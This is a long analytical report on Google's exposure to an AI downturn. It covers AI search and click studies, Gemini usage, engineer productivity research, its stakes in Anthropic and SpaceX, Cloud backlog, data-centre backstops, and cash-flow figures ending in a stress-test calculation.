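The best-known study is by the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation. It analysed nearly 69,000 Google searches made in March 2025 by 900 American adults who had agreed to share their browsing data. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of searches with a summary and 15% of those without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of the searches that had one. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of searches with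 a summary, compared with 16% of those without.

Pew did not assign summaries at random, so they may not account for the whole difference. Google tends to show summaries for long, question-like searches, and people asking a question may need fewer clicks anyway. Google criticised the method and the choice of searches. *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks* (Montti, 2026) describes a newer study with a similar result. It tracked more than 1,000 users and found that AI Mode sent fewer clicks to websites and that people disliked using it. Pichai says AI features in Search send "billions of clicks to websites every week". That is compatible with both studies, since he did not say how many clicks the same searches would have sent without AI.

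The larger problem with using this research to assess Hassabis's claim is that it mostly counts clicks on ordinary links, which earn Google nothing directly. A newspaper can lose half its visitors from Google without changing Google's revenue, and some businesses that lose free visitors may even buy ads to replace them.

There is less evidence on paid clicks. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, studied about 3,100 search terms across 42 organisations and found that on searches with an AI Overview, the share of people who clicked on an ad fell from about 20% in mid-2024 to about 6% in September 2025. But Seer chose informational searches, where AI answers are most likely to satisfy people and advertisers have the least to sell.

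Some advertisers have moved money away from search ads. Marshall Evans, who buys them for small businesses, spent $2,000 a month for one client in 2025 and now spends $500, with the rest going to streaming services and Reddit, according to a New York Times report summarised in *Google's Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly* (Landymore, 2026). Landymore concludes that fewer people are seeing and clicking on Google's ads, but the 8% rise in paid clicks contradicts that for Google as a whole. He also points out that search advertising fell below half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time. Search itself grew, though, and its share fell because Cloud doubled. At most, the evidence supports the claim that AI answers lower paid clicks per search, and that growth in searches has so far more than made up for it.

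### The Gemini app

Google's other large AI product for consumers is the Gemini app, a chatbot that competes with ChatGPT. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that its monthly users rose from 650 million in the third quarter of 2025 to 950 million in the second quarter of 2026, then passed one billion in the third. Growth has slowed to about 5% over the last three months. According to the measurement firm Comscore, the app's share of US prompts to seven AI assistants rose from 17% in January to 30% in June, while ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50%.

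The Gemini app has no advertisements, though they would make a billion users worth a great deal. Its income comes from subscriptions, and Google doesn't report how many people pay for AI plans or how much revenue those plans bring in. On the first-quarter call, Pichai said the company had 350 million paid subscriptions, but named YouTube and the storage service Google One as the main drivers. Schindler said AI plans had contributed a good part of Google One's revenue growth. He expected ad formats that work in AI Mode to work in the Gemini app too, but added, "we're not rushing anything here."

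Pichai describes the general approach as building the experience first, "followed by monetization". Google did this with YouTube and Maps, which ran for years before they earned much, so it is a reasonable plan for a company with plenty of profit. But every conversation uses computing power, so serving a billion people who pay nothing is expensive. In October, apparently to limit this expense, Google restricted free accounts to Flash-Lite, its cheapest model, and kept the stronger ones for subscribers.

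### Are Google's own staff more productive?

Most of what Google has published about its staff concerns software engineers. Its most careful study, now old, is a randomised trial that Elise Paradis and colleagues reported in 2024. In it, 96 Google engineers did a complex coding task, some with AI tools and some without. The tools suggested the next lines of code, adapted pasted code to its surroundings, and turned written instructions into code. Engineers who had them finished about 21% faster, after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the groups, but the margin of error was wide. Random assignment gave the researchers good reason to credit the tools with the difference. However, the trial covered only one task, and engineers also spend much of their week in meetings, reviewing code and deciding what to build. If coding takes a third of an engineer's time, doing it 21%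 faster frees about 7% of the week.

Google's executives more often cite the share of code that AI writes. Pichai put it at over a quarter of new code in October 2024, and Ashkenazi put it at about half in February 2026. This share doesn't measure how much faster engineers work. In June 2025, when it was above 30%, Pichai estimated in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI had made Google's engineers about 10% faster overall. Engineers still have to specify, check and correct what AI writes, and the code that is easiest to hand over may already have taken the least time to write.

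The tools have changed a lot since then. On the first-quarter call, Pichai described engineers who direct "fully autonomous digital task forces" and build "at a faster velocity", but he gave no figure. In July, he said a team working on the Chrome browser was "on track" to finish a two-year refactoring job in three months, eight times as fast as planned. Refactoring means reorganising existing code without changing what it does. AI is well suited to it because the new code can be tested against the old. The figure is closer to a best case than an average, because Pichai picked the team as an example and was forecasting its result.

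Independent measurement has come mainly from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, and its subjects were not Google employees. In early 2025 it randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks done by 16 experienced open-source programmers. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster, which is a good reason to distrust people's own impressions of how much time AI saves them. METR published results from a second round in February 2026. Programmers who had also taken part in the first round now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, but the margin of error in both groups included no effect. METR thought the real time savings were probably larger, because many programmers kept tasks out of the experiment that they no longer wanted to do without AI. Coding agents have also become far more capable since those tests.

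### From output to profit

Faster engineers make a company richer only if it cuts costs or earns more as a result. If a division of 1,000 engineers becomes 10% faster, it can produce 10% more software, or the same software with about 90 fewer engineers. If each engineer costs $400,000 a year, the smaller division saves about $36 million a year, minus the cost of the AI. The extra software brings in money only if somebody pays for it or uses Google more because of it. The Chrome team's refactoring, for example, might make later work cheaper, but no user will pay for it.

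So far Google has mostly chosen to increase output. Its research and development costs rose 26% in the first quarter of 2026, faster than revenue, and Ashkenazi attributed the increase to pay for AI specialists and to depreciation. She said Google would keep hiring in AI and Cloud. She also credited AI coding tools, among other things, with helping profit margins, but didn't say by how much. Any savings from productivity are much smaller than the increases in spending.

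Google cut the cost of its core AI responses in Search by more than 30% after it moved them to Gemini 3, and in July Pichai said that an AI Mode response had never been cheaper to produce. Lower costs matter as much as better ads because both raise the profit on each answer. But Google has not published the cost of an answer, only how much it has fallen, and total costs can still rise if people ask for many more answers.

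Google Services' revenue rose from $89.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $96.3 billion in the third, but its operating income fell from $40.6 billion to $39.2 billion. Compared with a year earlier, its operating income grew by between $2 billion and $3 billion, excluding European fines. Over the same year, the cost of shared AI research rose 71%, or about $3.2 billion, to $7.7 billion a quarter. The increase in research costs was therefore at least as large as the increase in profit from Google's consumer products. Cloud also uses that research and its profit grew much more, so AI isn't necessarily losing money for Alphabet. But the latest results gave little support to Hassabis's version of the argument, in which AI makes the old products more profitable.

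### The innovator's dilemma

In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), the Harvard professor Clayton Christensen argued that well-run companies often lose to newcomers when a technology changes because they keep doing what normally works. They listen to their best customers and invest where profits are highest. A new technology often begins with lower profits and appeals to less valuable customers, so sensible managers put it aside. It then improves until the old customers want it too, and by that time the newcomers are ahead. An established company can adopt the technology earlier, but doing so puts its current profits at risk.

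NPR's *Can Google win the AI race without killing its cash cow?* (2026) applies Christensen's theory to Search. Google employees invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017. The company then built a chatbot called Meena, which staff used, but did not release it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google had to catch up. On Christensen's theory, Google may have held Meena back because it was earning so much from links and ads that it had little reason to offer a product that gave people the answer directly. In *Nothing Is On Fire At Google*, Dias (2026) argues that the same incentives may still lead Google to protect Search when it should disrupt it, despite the company's advantages in data, chips and distribution.

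Marissa Mayer, an early Google executive who now runs an AI start-up and still owns Google shares, disagrees. "This is not a technology that's happening to Google," she told NPR. "They helped invent this new technology." But inventing a technology did not save the companies Christensen studied. Engineers at the disk-drive maker Seagate built working prototypes of a smaller drive in the mid-1980s, but the company shelved them when its main customers showed little interest. Newer firms then took the market for drives in portable computers.

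Google's actions since 2023 are better evidence. The failing companies Christensen described held back a new product because it earned less than the old one. Google has offered AI Mode to a billion people even though it also earns less, and has told investors so. Google was expanding AI Mode's advertising in late October, the same week one user reported that the AI Mode button had disappeared from his browser. Some news sites took his report as a sign of retreat, but nobody else confirmed it. Google is now clearly willing to disrupt itself, as Hassabis said it must.

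Even if Google is willing to change its search business, the new business may be worse than the old one. In ordinary search, Google had few serious rivals and advertisers had few alternatives. It now competes with ChatGPT and others for the same questions, and each answer costs more to produce than a list of links. Thomas Monteiro, an analyst at Investing.com, told the New York Times that Google is turning the best business in the world into one "that doesn't have the same advantages". It isn't clear from the 2026 figures whether he is right. Search is still growing at 12%, which is strong for a company of Google's size, but two or three more quarters of slowing clicks would make his view hard to dispute.

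### What would remain if AI funding dried up?

Most of what AI adds to Search doesn't depend on investors in AI companies. Google has already trained the models and runs them largely on its own machines, and the shops, banks and insurers that pay for the ads would still want customers. If a burst led to a recession, they would bid less for ads beside AI answers and ordinary links alike. Google's coding tools would also keep working if AI shares fell. Productivity gains might even become more visible in the accounts, since a company under pressure is more likely to cut its payroll when work gets faster.

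A burst could also ease the innovator's dilemma. Google is pushing AI Mode even though it doesn't yet earn as much as ordinary search, partly because people can take their questions elsewhere. If rivals that rely on outside funding had to raise prices or restrict their free versions, Google could add ads faster and would have less need to give away expensive answers. Some ChatGPT users would probably move to Gemini, but at first they would mainly add to Google's costs because the Gemini app shows no ads.

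The gains that Google expects but has yet to make are most at risk. New chips and better models have made AI answers cheaper to produce, and further improvements in both would come more slowly if Google cut its research and construction.

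## How would trouble at AI start-ups reach Google?

The start-ups Hassabis criticised at Davos had raised billions without a product. Google would lose little if they failed, because few are large enough to affect its accounts. Google has much closer ties to start-ups that do have products, above all Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Google owns part of Anthropic and rents computing power to it. It also guarantees the rent on data centres that other companies use. If AI companies got into trouble, Google's shareholdings could lose value, Google Cloud could lose customers, or Google could have to pay the rent it has guaranteed.

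### The stakes in Anthropic and SpaceX

According to press reports, Google has invested $13.3 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and agreed to invest up to $30 billion more if Anthropic meets certain targets. Alphabet valued its shares in privately owned firms at $124.3 billion in its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly accounts to June. It said these were mostly an investment in "a private company", which is almost certainly Anthropic.

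Alphabet also listed $20.0 billion of future funding for a private company, payable in stages through 2030 as the company meets operational and financial milestones. If this is the Anthropic deal, Google may already have paid part of the $30 billion, since it spent $22.1 billion on private shareholdings in the first half of 2026. If the bubble burst, the remaining commitment would be a smaller risk than its size suggests, because a laboratory in serious trouble would probably miss its milestones and Google would not have to pay.

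Google's other large holding is in SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns the AI laboratory xAI. SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026, and at the end of that month Google's shares in it were worth $94.1 billion. Together with the private holdings, they were worth $218 billion, about a third of Alphabet's net assets.

### How a $99 billion gain became a loss

A private company has no daily share price, so Google first records its stake at the price it paid. It changes that value when the company sells similar shares at a different price, or when Google judges that the stake has lost value. Suppose Google pays $1 billion for a tenth of a start-up, and new investors later buy shares at a price that values the company at $50 billion. Google's tenth is now worth $5 billion, and Google adds $4 billion to its profit without selling anything.

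Fortune (2026) reported that this produced a gain of $99.0 billion on all of Alphabet's shareholdings in the second quarter of 2026, mostly from Anthropic and SpaceX. After tax, the gain made up $77.1 billion of the quarter's $112.2 billion net income. The shares Google actually sold that quarter brought in only $490 million more than it had paid for them.

Google values its shares in a listed company such as SpaceX at the market price at the end of each quarter. SpaceX's share price fell from $170.86 to $150.86 during the third quarter, and Alphabet recorded a loss of $8.7 billion on its shareholdings. *Alphabet’s SpaceX Bet Wiped 55 Cents Off Its Earnings* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes Ashkenazi telling investors that the loss was "due primarily" to SpaceX. The fall in SpaceX's price would have cut the value of the shares Google held in June by about $11 billion, so its other holdings probably rose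 by more than $2 billion.

Pre-tax income from shareholdings fell by almost $108 billion from one quarter to the next, while operating income fell only from $40.8 billion to $40.6 billion. The loss also used no cash, and Rijo points out that Alphabet adds it back when calculating its cash flow.

Paper losses would still matter if Google needed to raise money. Alphabet reported $242.5 billion of cash and marketable securities in June, but $80.0 billion of that was SpaceX shares under short-term restrictions on selling. Without those shares, it had $162.5 billion. Google can't freely sell its other $14.1 billion of SpaceX shares until after the third quarter of 2027. If AI shares crashed, most of its gain on SpaceX might disappear before it could sell.

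If the SpaceX and private holdings both lost 80% of their June value, Alphabet would record a loss on them of about $175 billion before tax. That is more than the roughly $157 billion of operating income it earned in the four quarters to September 2026, so it could easily report a net loss for the year. But Google would not have to pay out any cash because of the fall, and its net assets would still exceed $460 billion. A collapse in these shares therefore threatens the second sense of "fine", staying profitable, if profit means net income, but it would not come close to making Google insolvent.

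### What Anthropic's debut did to the stake

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in an initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It sold the shares at $83 each. They opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

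At that price, every 1% of Anthropic was worth $17.5 billion. Google has not published its current stake. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Google owned 14%, according to court filings, but Anthropic has issued many new shares since then, and Google has bought more. If Google owned 10% at the first close, its stake was worth about $175 billion. Any stake above roughly 7% would have been worth more than all of Google's private holdings in June.

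The listing makes Google's profit more volatile. While Anthropic was private, its recorded value could stay the same for months between funding rounds, even if investors had become gloomier about AI. Google will now have to value its stake at the market price every quarter. If it owns 10% and Anthropic's shares halve from their first close, Alphabet would record a loss of about $87 billion, more than twice its operating income for the third quarter. The stake would still be worth several times the $13.3 billion that Google reportedly paid.

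Anthropic is, however, a safer customer than before. It has $81.3 billion of new money and could pay large Cloud bills for some time even if investors gave it no more.

### How much of Cloud's backlog comes from AI laboratories?

Google Cloud's revenue backlog was $155 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025)). By the first quarter of 2026 it had "nearly doubled quarter on quarter to over $460 billion", Pichai said in Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). It reached $513.9 billion in June. Alphabet's total backlog, nearly all of it from Cloud, was $567.7 billion at the end of September.

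Part of the jump in early 2026 came from Alphabet starting to count contracts lasting a year or less. But short contracts are unlikely to explain an increase of more than $200 billion in three months. A few very large orders are a better explanation, and AI laboratories are among the few customers that place orders that large.

Anthropic has agreed to take at least five gigawatts of computing capacity from Google. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and a data centre that uses that much power costs tens of billions of dollars to build and equip. Alphabet has not published how much of the backlog comes from Anthropic or from AI laboratories as a group. Hassabis's claim is hard to test without those figures, because $500 billion owed by thousands of banks, retailers and hospitals would be much safer than the same sum owed mainly by a handful of laboratories.

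The contracts in Google's backlog give it some protection because customers can't cancel them. But if a customer goes bankrupt, Google has only a claim in court, alongside the customer's other creditors. Google records revenue only when it will probably collect the money. This keeps doubtful sales out of its accounts, but doesn't recover the cost of data centres it has already built for them.

In June, Alphabet expected to deliver just over half of its backlog within two years, or about $130 billion a year, slightly more than Cloud's revenue at its third-quarter rate. If AI laboratories account for 40% of this and can pay for only half of what they ordered, Google would miss out on $26 billion a year. It would save some electricity but still bear most of the cost of the machines, so operating income could fall short by nearly the same amount, about a sixth of Google's operating income over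 the past four quarters. Google could absorb that, but if a recession also reduced advertising revenue by 10%, the combined loss would be almost a third of operating income.

Google could also offer the unused machines to other customers or run its own models on them. This works well if one laboratory fails because a competitor has taken its users, since the competitor will need more computing power, but badly if demand falls everywhere at once.

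### When Google's money comes back as revenue

Critics call AI investment circular when a supplier funds a customer, which then spends the money on the supplier's products. Suppose Google invests $10 billion in a laboratory, which spends all of it on Google Cloud. At Cloud's recent margin of 36%, the computing power costs Google $6.4 billion to provide. Google reports $10 billion of revenue and $3.6 billion of operating income, and it records its shares in the laboratory at $10 billion. In effect, it has bought those shares with computing that cost $6.4 billion to provide.

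If new investors then pay twice as much for the laboratory's shares, Google also records a paper gain of $10 billion. This single deal has raised Google's revenue, operating income and investment gains, but Google has paid out $6.4 billion more than it has received.

Such a deal can be sound. If the laboratory's customers pay more for its products than it spends on the computing to provide them, it could have bought the same capacity with another investor's money, and Google's investment only lets it grow sooner. The deal inflates demand if the laboratory sells its products for less than they cost and can keep buying computing only while investors supply more money. Google may then mistake its own cash for demand and build more data centres to meet it.

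Google is a minority owner, supplier and future guarantor of Crux AI, its venture with the investment firm Blackstone. Google's backlog includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux, Rijo reported, and it has promised $10.0 billion of backstops for the venture, according to Sean (2026), in *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*. If Crux finds enough paying customers, Google will earn money as owner and supplier and pay nothing as guarantor. If it doesn't, Google could lose in all three roles. However, the contract is only 3% of the backlog, and Google's partners would bear part of any loss.

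Circular money can't explain most of Cloud's growth so far. Cloud took in $134 billion from the beginning of 2025 to September 2026, about ten times what Google has reportedly invested in Anthropic since 2023. Even if Anthropic had spent every dollar of that investment on Cloud during that time, about 90% of the revenue would have come from elsewhere. Some of the rest may come from AI laboratories funded by other investors. That money isn't circular from Google's point of view, but it could stop just as suddenly.

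Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, worries about the wider web of deals between AI companies and their suppliers. "This ecosystem is propping itself up," he told Roytburg (2026), in *AI is forcing Big Tech to do something it's never done*. But he refused to call it circular because, he said, consumers and businesses were spending on AI at a rate of $120 billion a year, up from nothing two years earlier.

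Luria's estimate is good evidence that AI has real customers, but it doesn't show that they spend enough. Alphabet alone spent $132.0 billion on capital expenditure in the first nine months of 2026, more than he estimated all those customers would spend in a year. The two figures needn't match, because some of Alphabet's spending supports Search and YouTube, and data centres last for years. But the industry needs customer spending to keep growing very fast, and if growth slowed, laboratories without another source of income would run short of money first.

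### Guarantees for other companies' data centres

A developer usually borrows the money to build a data centre, and lenders want to know that a tenant will pay the rent for ten years or more. Many AI companies are too young or lose too much money to reassure them. Google solves this problem by promising to cover the rent if the tenant doesn't pay. The developer can then borrow more cheaply, because the lender is relying on Google's credit.

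TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner that was moving into AI data centres, announced such a deal in August 2025. Google backed $3.2 billion of the obligations of TeraWulf's tenant, the young cloud company Fluidstack. In return, Google received rights to buy shares that would give it about 14% of TeraWulf, so it can gain from these arrangements as well as lose.

Google might have to pay up to about $51 billion under two kinds of promise in its June accounts: $43.8 billion of backstops for data centres and $7.6 billion of guarantees for power equipment. The power guarantees help energy companies order equipment with long delivery times for projects that will supply Google. Roytburg reported in July 2026 that Google had "spent" some $51 billion on backstops. That figure matches the maximum Google might have to pay, but Google had not spent the money.

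| Maximum Google might have to pay, $ billion | December 2025 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed data-centre backstops | 16.9 | 43.8 | 48.0 |
| Power-equipment guarantees | 5.7 | 7.6 | 22.8 |
| Total | 22.6 | 51.4 | 70.8 |

The December figure for power equipment comes from *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in Alphabet's annual report, and the September figures come from Sean's account of the third-quarter filing. Google had promised another $27.7 billion of data-centre backstops that it had not yet signed, including those for Crux. These bring the total to $98.5 billion, nearly twice the July figure.

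Google has to pay only if a tenant defaults in a way the agreement specifies. It then covers the lease payments and, in some deals, the electricity bill. In return, it can take over the building and either use it or sublet it. Under certain conditions, it can also end the arrangement with a single payment, which the other side may partly offset with cash or shares.

Suppose a tenant agrees to pay $1 billion a year for 15 years, and Google backs the whole $15 billion. The tenant pays for three years and then fails, with $12 billion still owed. If Google can sublet the building for half the rent, it loses $500 million a year, or $6 billion in total. If it needs the space and would have paid the full rent anyway, it loses nothing. If nobody wants the building, it loses all $12 billion.

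In June Alphabet estimated the fair value of its data-centre backstops as a liability of $815 million, less than 2% of the maximum it could have to pay. The estimate depends partly on how likely the tenants are to default. In December the liability was about 0.4% of the maximum, so it has grown much faster than the backstops. Such estimates are least reliable in a crash, when many tenants could fail together and rents would also fall.

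Even so, the annual cost looks manageable. If every tenant defaulted at once and the $48.0 billion fell due evenly over 12 years, Google would pay $4 billion a year, less than 3% of its recent operating income. The backstops it has promised but not yet signed would raise this to about $6 billion. Google might have to pay the power guarantees sooner, because they cover equipment orders rather than long leases, but it could receive some of the equipment in return.

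Luria dislikes such promises because the term "off-balance-sheet" reminds him of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. The comparison is unfair to Google in one important way, because Google publishes the maximum it could owe. But Google doesn't name the tenants, so outsiders can't tell whether those tenants also owe money to Google Cloud or depend on a company in which Google owns shares. If they do, one failure could cause Google several losses. An AI laboratory that ran out of money might stop paying both Google and a smaller cloud company. The smaller company might then default on a lease that Google guarantees, and Google's shares in the laboratory would lose value.

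### How a bust could help Google

Google competes with many of the companies that a bust would hurt. If OpenAI had to charge more or offer less, for example, Google could keep more users and show them more ads. Google has no known stake in OpenAI, so it would lose much less from trouble there than from trouble at Anthropic.

Anthropic's Claude competes with Gemini, but Anthropic also pays Google for computing power. If Anthropic lost a business customer to Gemini, Google would gain a sale but might lose some Cloud revenue, and its Anthropic shares could fall in value. Google is therefore partly protected whichever company wins, but it can't profit from the failure of every rival.

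A bust would make staff cheaper for Google to hire. In 2025 it paid about $2.4 billion to license technology from the coding start-up Windsurf and hire its chief executive and some of its researchers. After a bust, fewer companies could afford to compete for such people, and many employees of failed start-ups would be looking for work. Companies would cost less to buy too. In March 2026 Google paid $29.5 billion for the security firm Wiz and $5.9 billion for Intersect, which develops renewable energy. Antitrust law would limit what Google could buy, though. A court has already found it to be an illegal monopolist, so it could expect close scrutiny if it tried to buy a major AI rival.

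Chips and data centres would probably become cheaper too, but Google might not benefit much at first because it has already signed very large long-term purchase commitments, some at prices or quantities it agreed during the boom. It would benefit more if its backstops gave it access to finished buildings it needed, since it could then cancel or delay some of its own construction.

Google's largest saving could come from less pressure to outbuild its rivals. In July 2024 Pichai told investors that the risk of investing too little in AI was much greater than the risk of investing too much. That makes sense when a rival could use extra computing power to train a better model and take Google's users. If OpenAI and others had to stop expanding, Google could slow its own expansion without falling behind. At the third-quarter rate of spending, a 25% cut in capital expenditure would save about $51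 billion a year, roughly twice the Cloud revenue lost in the earlier example.

Microsoft, Amazon and Meta also have large established businesses and could compete with Google for the same people and equipment. Luria expects Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet all to profit for years from supplying computing power. He told Roytburg that when Alphabet's shares were near $400 earlier in 2026, investors had valued it "as if it was the only winner". By July the shares were at around $320, which he thought was a more reasonable price for one of several winners.

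The losses would also come before most of the gains. Google would have to mark down its shares in listed companies at the end of the quarter, and customers could stop paying within months. Cheaper staff and weaker rivals would help its profits over several years, but only if Google still had enough cash to hire, make acquisitions and keep developing its models while others cut back.

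## How much has Google committed to AI, and could it pay in a severe bust?

In 2025, the year before Hassabis spoke at Davos, Google could easily afford its data centres. Its operations brought in about $165 billion and it spent $91.4 billion on capital expenditure, leaving roughly $73 billion of free cash flow. Within months of his remarks, it was spending more cash than it generated.

In February 2026 Alphabet forecast capital expenditure of $175–185 billion for the year. By July it had raised the forecast to $195–205 billion, according to The Next Web's *Alphabet locked in $811 billion of future spending on AI infrastructure* (2026). The table uses figures from Rijo, Gerut and Alphabet, and small differences are due to rounding.

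| $ billion | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 48.4 | 24.0 | 24.5 |
| Q4 2025 | 52.4 | 27.9 | 24.5 |
| Q1 2026 | 45.8 | 35.7 | 10.1 |
| Q2 2026 | 39.1 | 44.9 | −5.9 |
| Q3 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |

Most of the change comes from capital expenditure, which more than doubled in a year and reached 40% of revenue. But operating cash flow also fell 13% between the two third quarters, even though operating income rose 30%. This is partly because Google put $3.2 billion into inventory in the third quarter of 2026, which doesn't yet count as a cost, and its customers' unpaid bills grew by $3.9 billion.

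The fourth quarter will probably be worse. Rijo calculates that Google has to spend another $63–73 billion by the end of December to meet its forecast. If its operations bring in as much cash as they did in the third quarter, free cash flow will be between minus $21 billion and minus $31 billion. Capital expenditure is likely to keep growing after that. Gerut gives an expected $300 billion for 2027, though Ashkenazi has put off the details until the next results.

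### Where the extra money came from

Google first stopped buying back its own shares. It had spent $28.3 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2025 but bought none in the first nine months of 2026. This was the easiest saving available, because suspending buybacks breaks no contract. In June, Google still had its board's permission to buy another $69.5 billion of shares.

Alphabet then began to sell shares. Gerut wrote that the company had announced raising $84.8 billion in June, but Alphabet's accounts show that it received $49.5 billion that month. A public sale of ordinary shares brought in $20.5 billion, and Berkshire Hathaway, the investment company that Warren Buffett built up, bought another $10.0 billion. The remaining $19.0 billion came from preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend and later turn into ordinary ones.

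Alphabet also arranged to sell up to $40 billion of ordinary shares gradually at market prices, but it had sold none of them by the end of June. The $84.8 billion must therefore include money that Alphabet had permission to raise but had not yet raised. The two amounts in the accounts add up to $89.5 billion, about $5 billion more than the reported figure. Banks that run a share sale can usually buy about 15% more shares than the company first offers, which would explain most of the difference if the report used the original size of the sale.

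Alphabet sold another $12.4 billion of shares in the third quarter, probably under the gradual programme. That brought the total it had raised from investors to about $62 billion by the end of September. It may have permission to raise roughly $28 billion more.

Selling shares makes a company safer in a bust because it never has to repay the money. The preferred shares are nearly as safe for Google as ordinary ones. They cost it 6.25% a year, or about $1.2 billion, which it may pay in shares instead of cash. They convert automatically into ordinary shares in May 2029. If Alphabet's share price collapsed before then, the holders would bear most of the loss, because the number of ordinary shares they can receive is capped. The 86 million new ordinary shares sold in June added only 0.7% to the total, so existing shareholders gave up little.

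Google does have to repay its debt. Its long-term debt more than doubled from $46.5 billion in December 2025 to $98.2 billion in June 2026, and it sold another $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter. It borrowed in dollars, sterling, euros, yen, Swiss francs and Canadian dollars, and one of the sterling notes is due in 2126.

Those long terms matter more in a bust than the total. In June, only $2.0 billion of Alphabet's notes were due within a year, so it would have had little debt to repay in that time even if it couldn't sell new bonds. Its interest expense was also small. In the second quarter it was $1.3 billion, about 3% of operating income and slightly less than the interest Alphabet earned on its cash.

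Credit rating agencies grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay. In 2025 S&P rated Alphabet AA+, one step below its highest grade, and Moody's rated it Aa2, two steps below its highest. Both grades date from before most of the borrowing, so the interest rates investors accepted in 2026 are more useful evidence. Alphabet sold dollar notes that year at fixed rates between 3.70% and 5.75%, the last due in 2066. Lenders who feared for its survival would not have lent for 40 years at such rates. But a good rating is evidence only that Alphabet would be "fine" in the first sense, staying solvent.

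In the first half of 2026, Google's operations brought in $84.9 billion and it spent $80.6 billion on capital expenditure, so free cash flow was slightly positive. It also raised about $106 billion from investors and lenders, including by selling shares and notes, but the accounts don't suggest it did so because it could no longer pay for its data centres. It spent $33.7 billion of its cash on acquisitions and $22.1 billion on stakes in private companies, and much of what remained went into its reserve. Excluding the SpaceX shares it couldn't freely sell, its cash and securities grew from $126.8 billion to $162.5 billion.

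The six-month picture didn't change clearly until the third quarter, and even then Google raised $41.1 billion to cover a shortfall of $9.1 billion. It has been raising money well before it needs it. That is prudent if managers fear that markets might close, but they would also do it if they planned to spend much more.

### What Google has promised to buy

At the end of June, Google had $811.0 billion of purchase commitments and similar obligations, of which $200.7 billion was short-term. The Next Web reports that the total had grown by nearly $500 billion in three months. Rijo puts the total at the end of September at about $1.08 trillion, including $924.4 billion of purchase commitments. His total may include more kinds of obligation than the June figure, so the increase over the summer could be between about $113 billion and $270 billion.

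Nearly all of the long-term contracts seem to be newer than the Davos interview. The note on commitments in the June accounts lists $707.0 billion in contracts with more than a year to run, mostly with suppliers of computing equipment. Six months earlier, *Commitments and Contingencies* listed a single figure under the same heading, $7.7 billion for content licences. Google had other orders outstanding in December, but its long-term supply contracts were far smaller in volume than they are now, so Hassabis was describing a company that had committed much less.

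These commitments partly overlap with capital expenditure, so adding the two together would count some money twice. If Google signs a contract to buy $10 billion of servers over five years, the whole $10 billion appears as a commitment on the day it signs. As the servers arrive, $2 billion a year moves from commitments to capital expenditure. Some contracts are for electricity, television rights and parts for the TPU systems that Google sells to customers, and payments for these reduce operating cash flow instead.

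How far Google could escape its commitments in a bust depends on the kind of contract.

| Kind of commitment | Size | What Google could do in a bust |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term supply agreements, mostly running to 2030 | Most of $707.0 billion (June) | Negotiate a delay or pay to leave; the amounts are fixed or guaranteed |
| Energy contracts of two to 26 years | Part of the same $707.0 billion | Pay for a minimum quantity whether it uses the power or not, or pay a large fee to leave |
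| Open purchase orders and other short-term contracts | About $104 billion (June) | Cancel or delay some, depending on terms that Alphabet doesn't publish |
| Leases that have not yet started, mainly on data centres | $85.2 billion (June), $130.5 billion (September) | Sublet the building; the leases run for up to 26 years and Google can't cancel them |

Google could most easily stop spending it has not yet signed for, such as further phases of a data-centre site, orders for the next generation of chips, and new leases and acquisitions. In June, it owed $29.1 billion for purchases it had already received. Google would have to pay that bill in the first months of a bust, whatever it decided about future spending.

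The supply agreements are the largest item and the hardest to judge. A supplier with a guaranteed order can insist on payment. In a boom it could sell Google's order to someone else, but in a bust its other customers would be cutting back too, so it would badly want Google to pay. But a chip or memory maker that took Google to court would be suing one of the few large customers likely to be buying in five years. The two sides usually compromise by spreading deliveries over a longer period. Google could probably delay much of this spending but cancel little of it.

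When Google made its deep cut in capital expenditure in 2009, it owed suppliers nothing like these sums.

### A stress test

Nobody knows how much Google would lose in a bust, so the calculation below illustrates how much it could lose and still pay for its spending. It multiplies Google's cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 by four and subtracts what a bust might cost in a year.

The estimate assumes that Google's payments for traffic fall along with its advertising revenue. 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives advertising revenue of $82.0 billion and traffic payments of $16.4 billion for the quarter, so Google saves about 20 cents of each lost dollar of advertising revenue. The estimate also assumes that Google pays less tax when it earns less, using a rate of 17%, roughly what Alphabet paid in the first half of 2025, before large paper gains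 raised the rate. Finally, it assumes that Google saves nothing except tax when it loses Cloud revenue.

The formula is:

*Free cash flow = operating cash flow − 83% × (80% × lost advertising revenue + lost Cloud revenue) − payments on backstops and guarantees − capital expenditure*

In the mild case, advertising revenue falls by 10% and nothing else changes. Google takes in $328 billion a year from advertising at the third-quarter rate, so it loses $32.8 billion of revenue. Lower traffic payments reduce the loss to $26.2 billion, and lower taxes reduce it to $21.8 billion.

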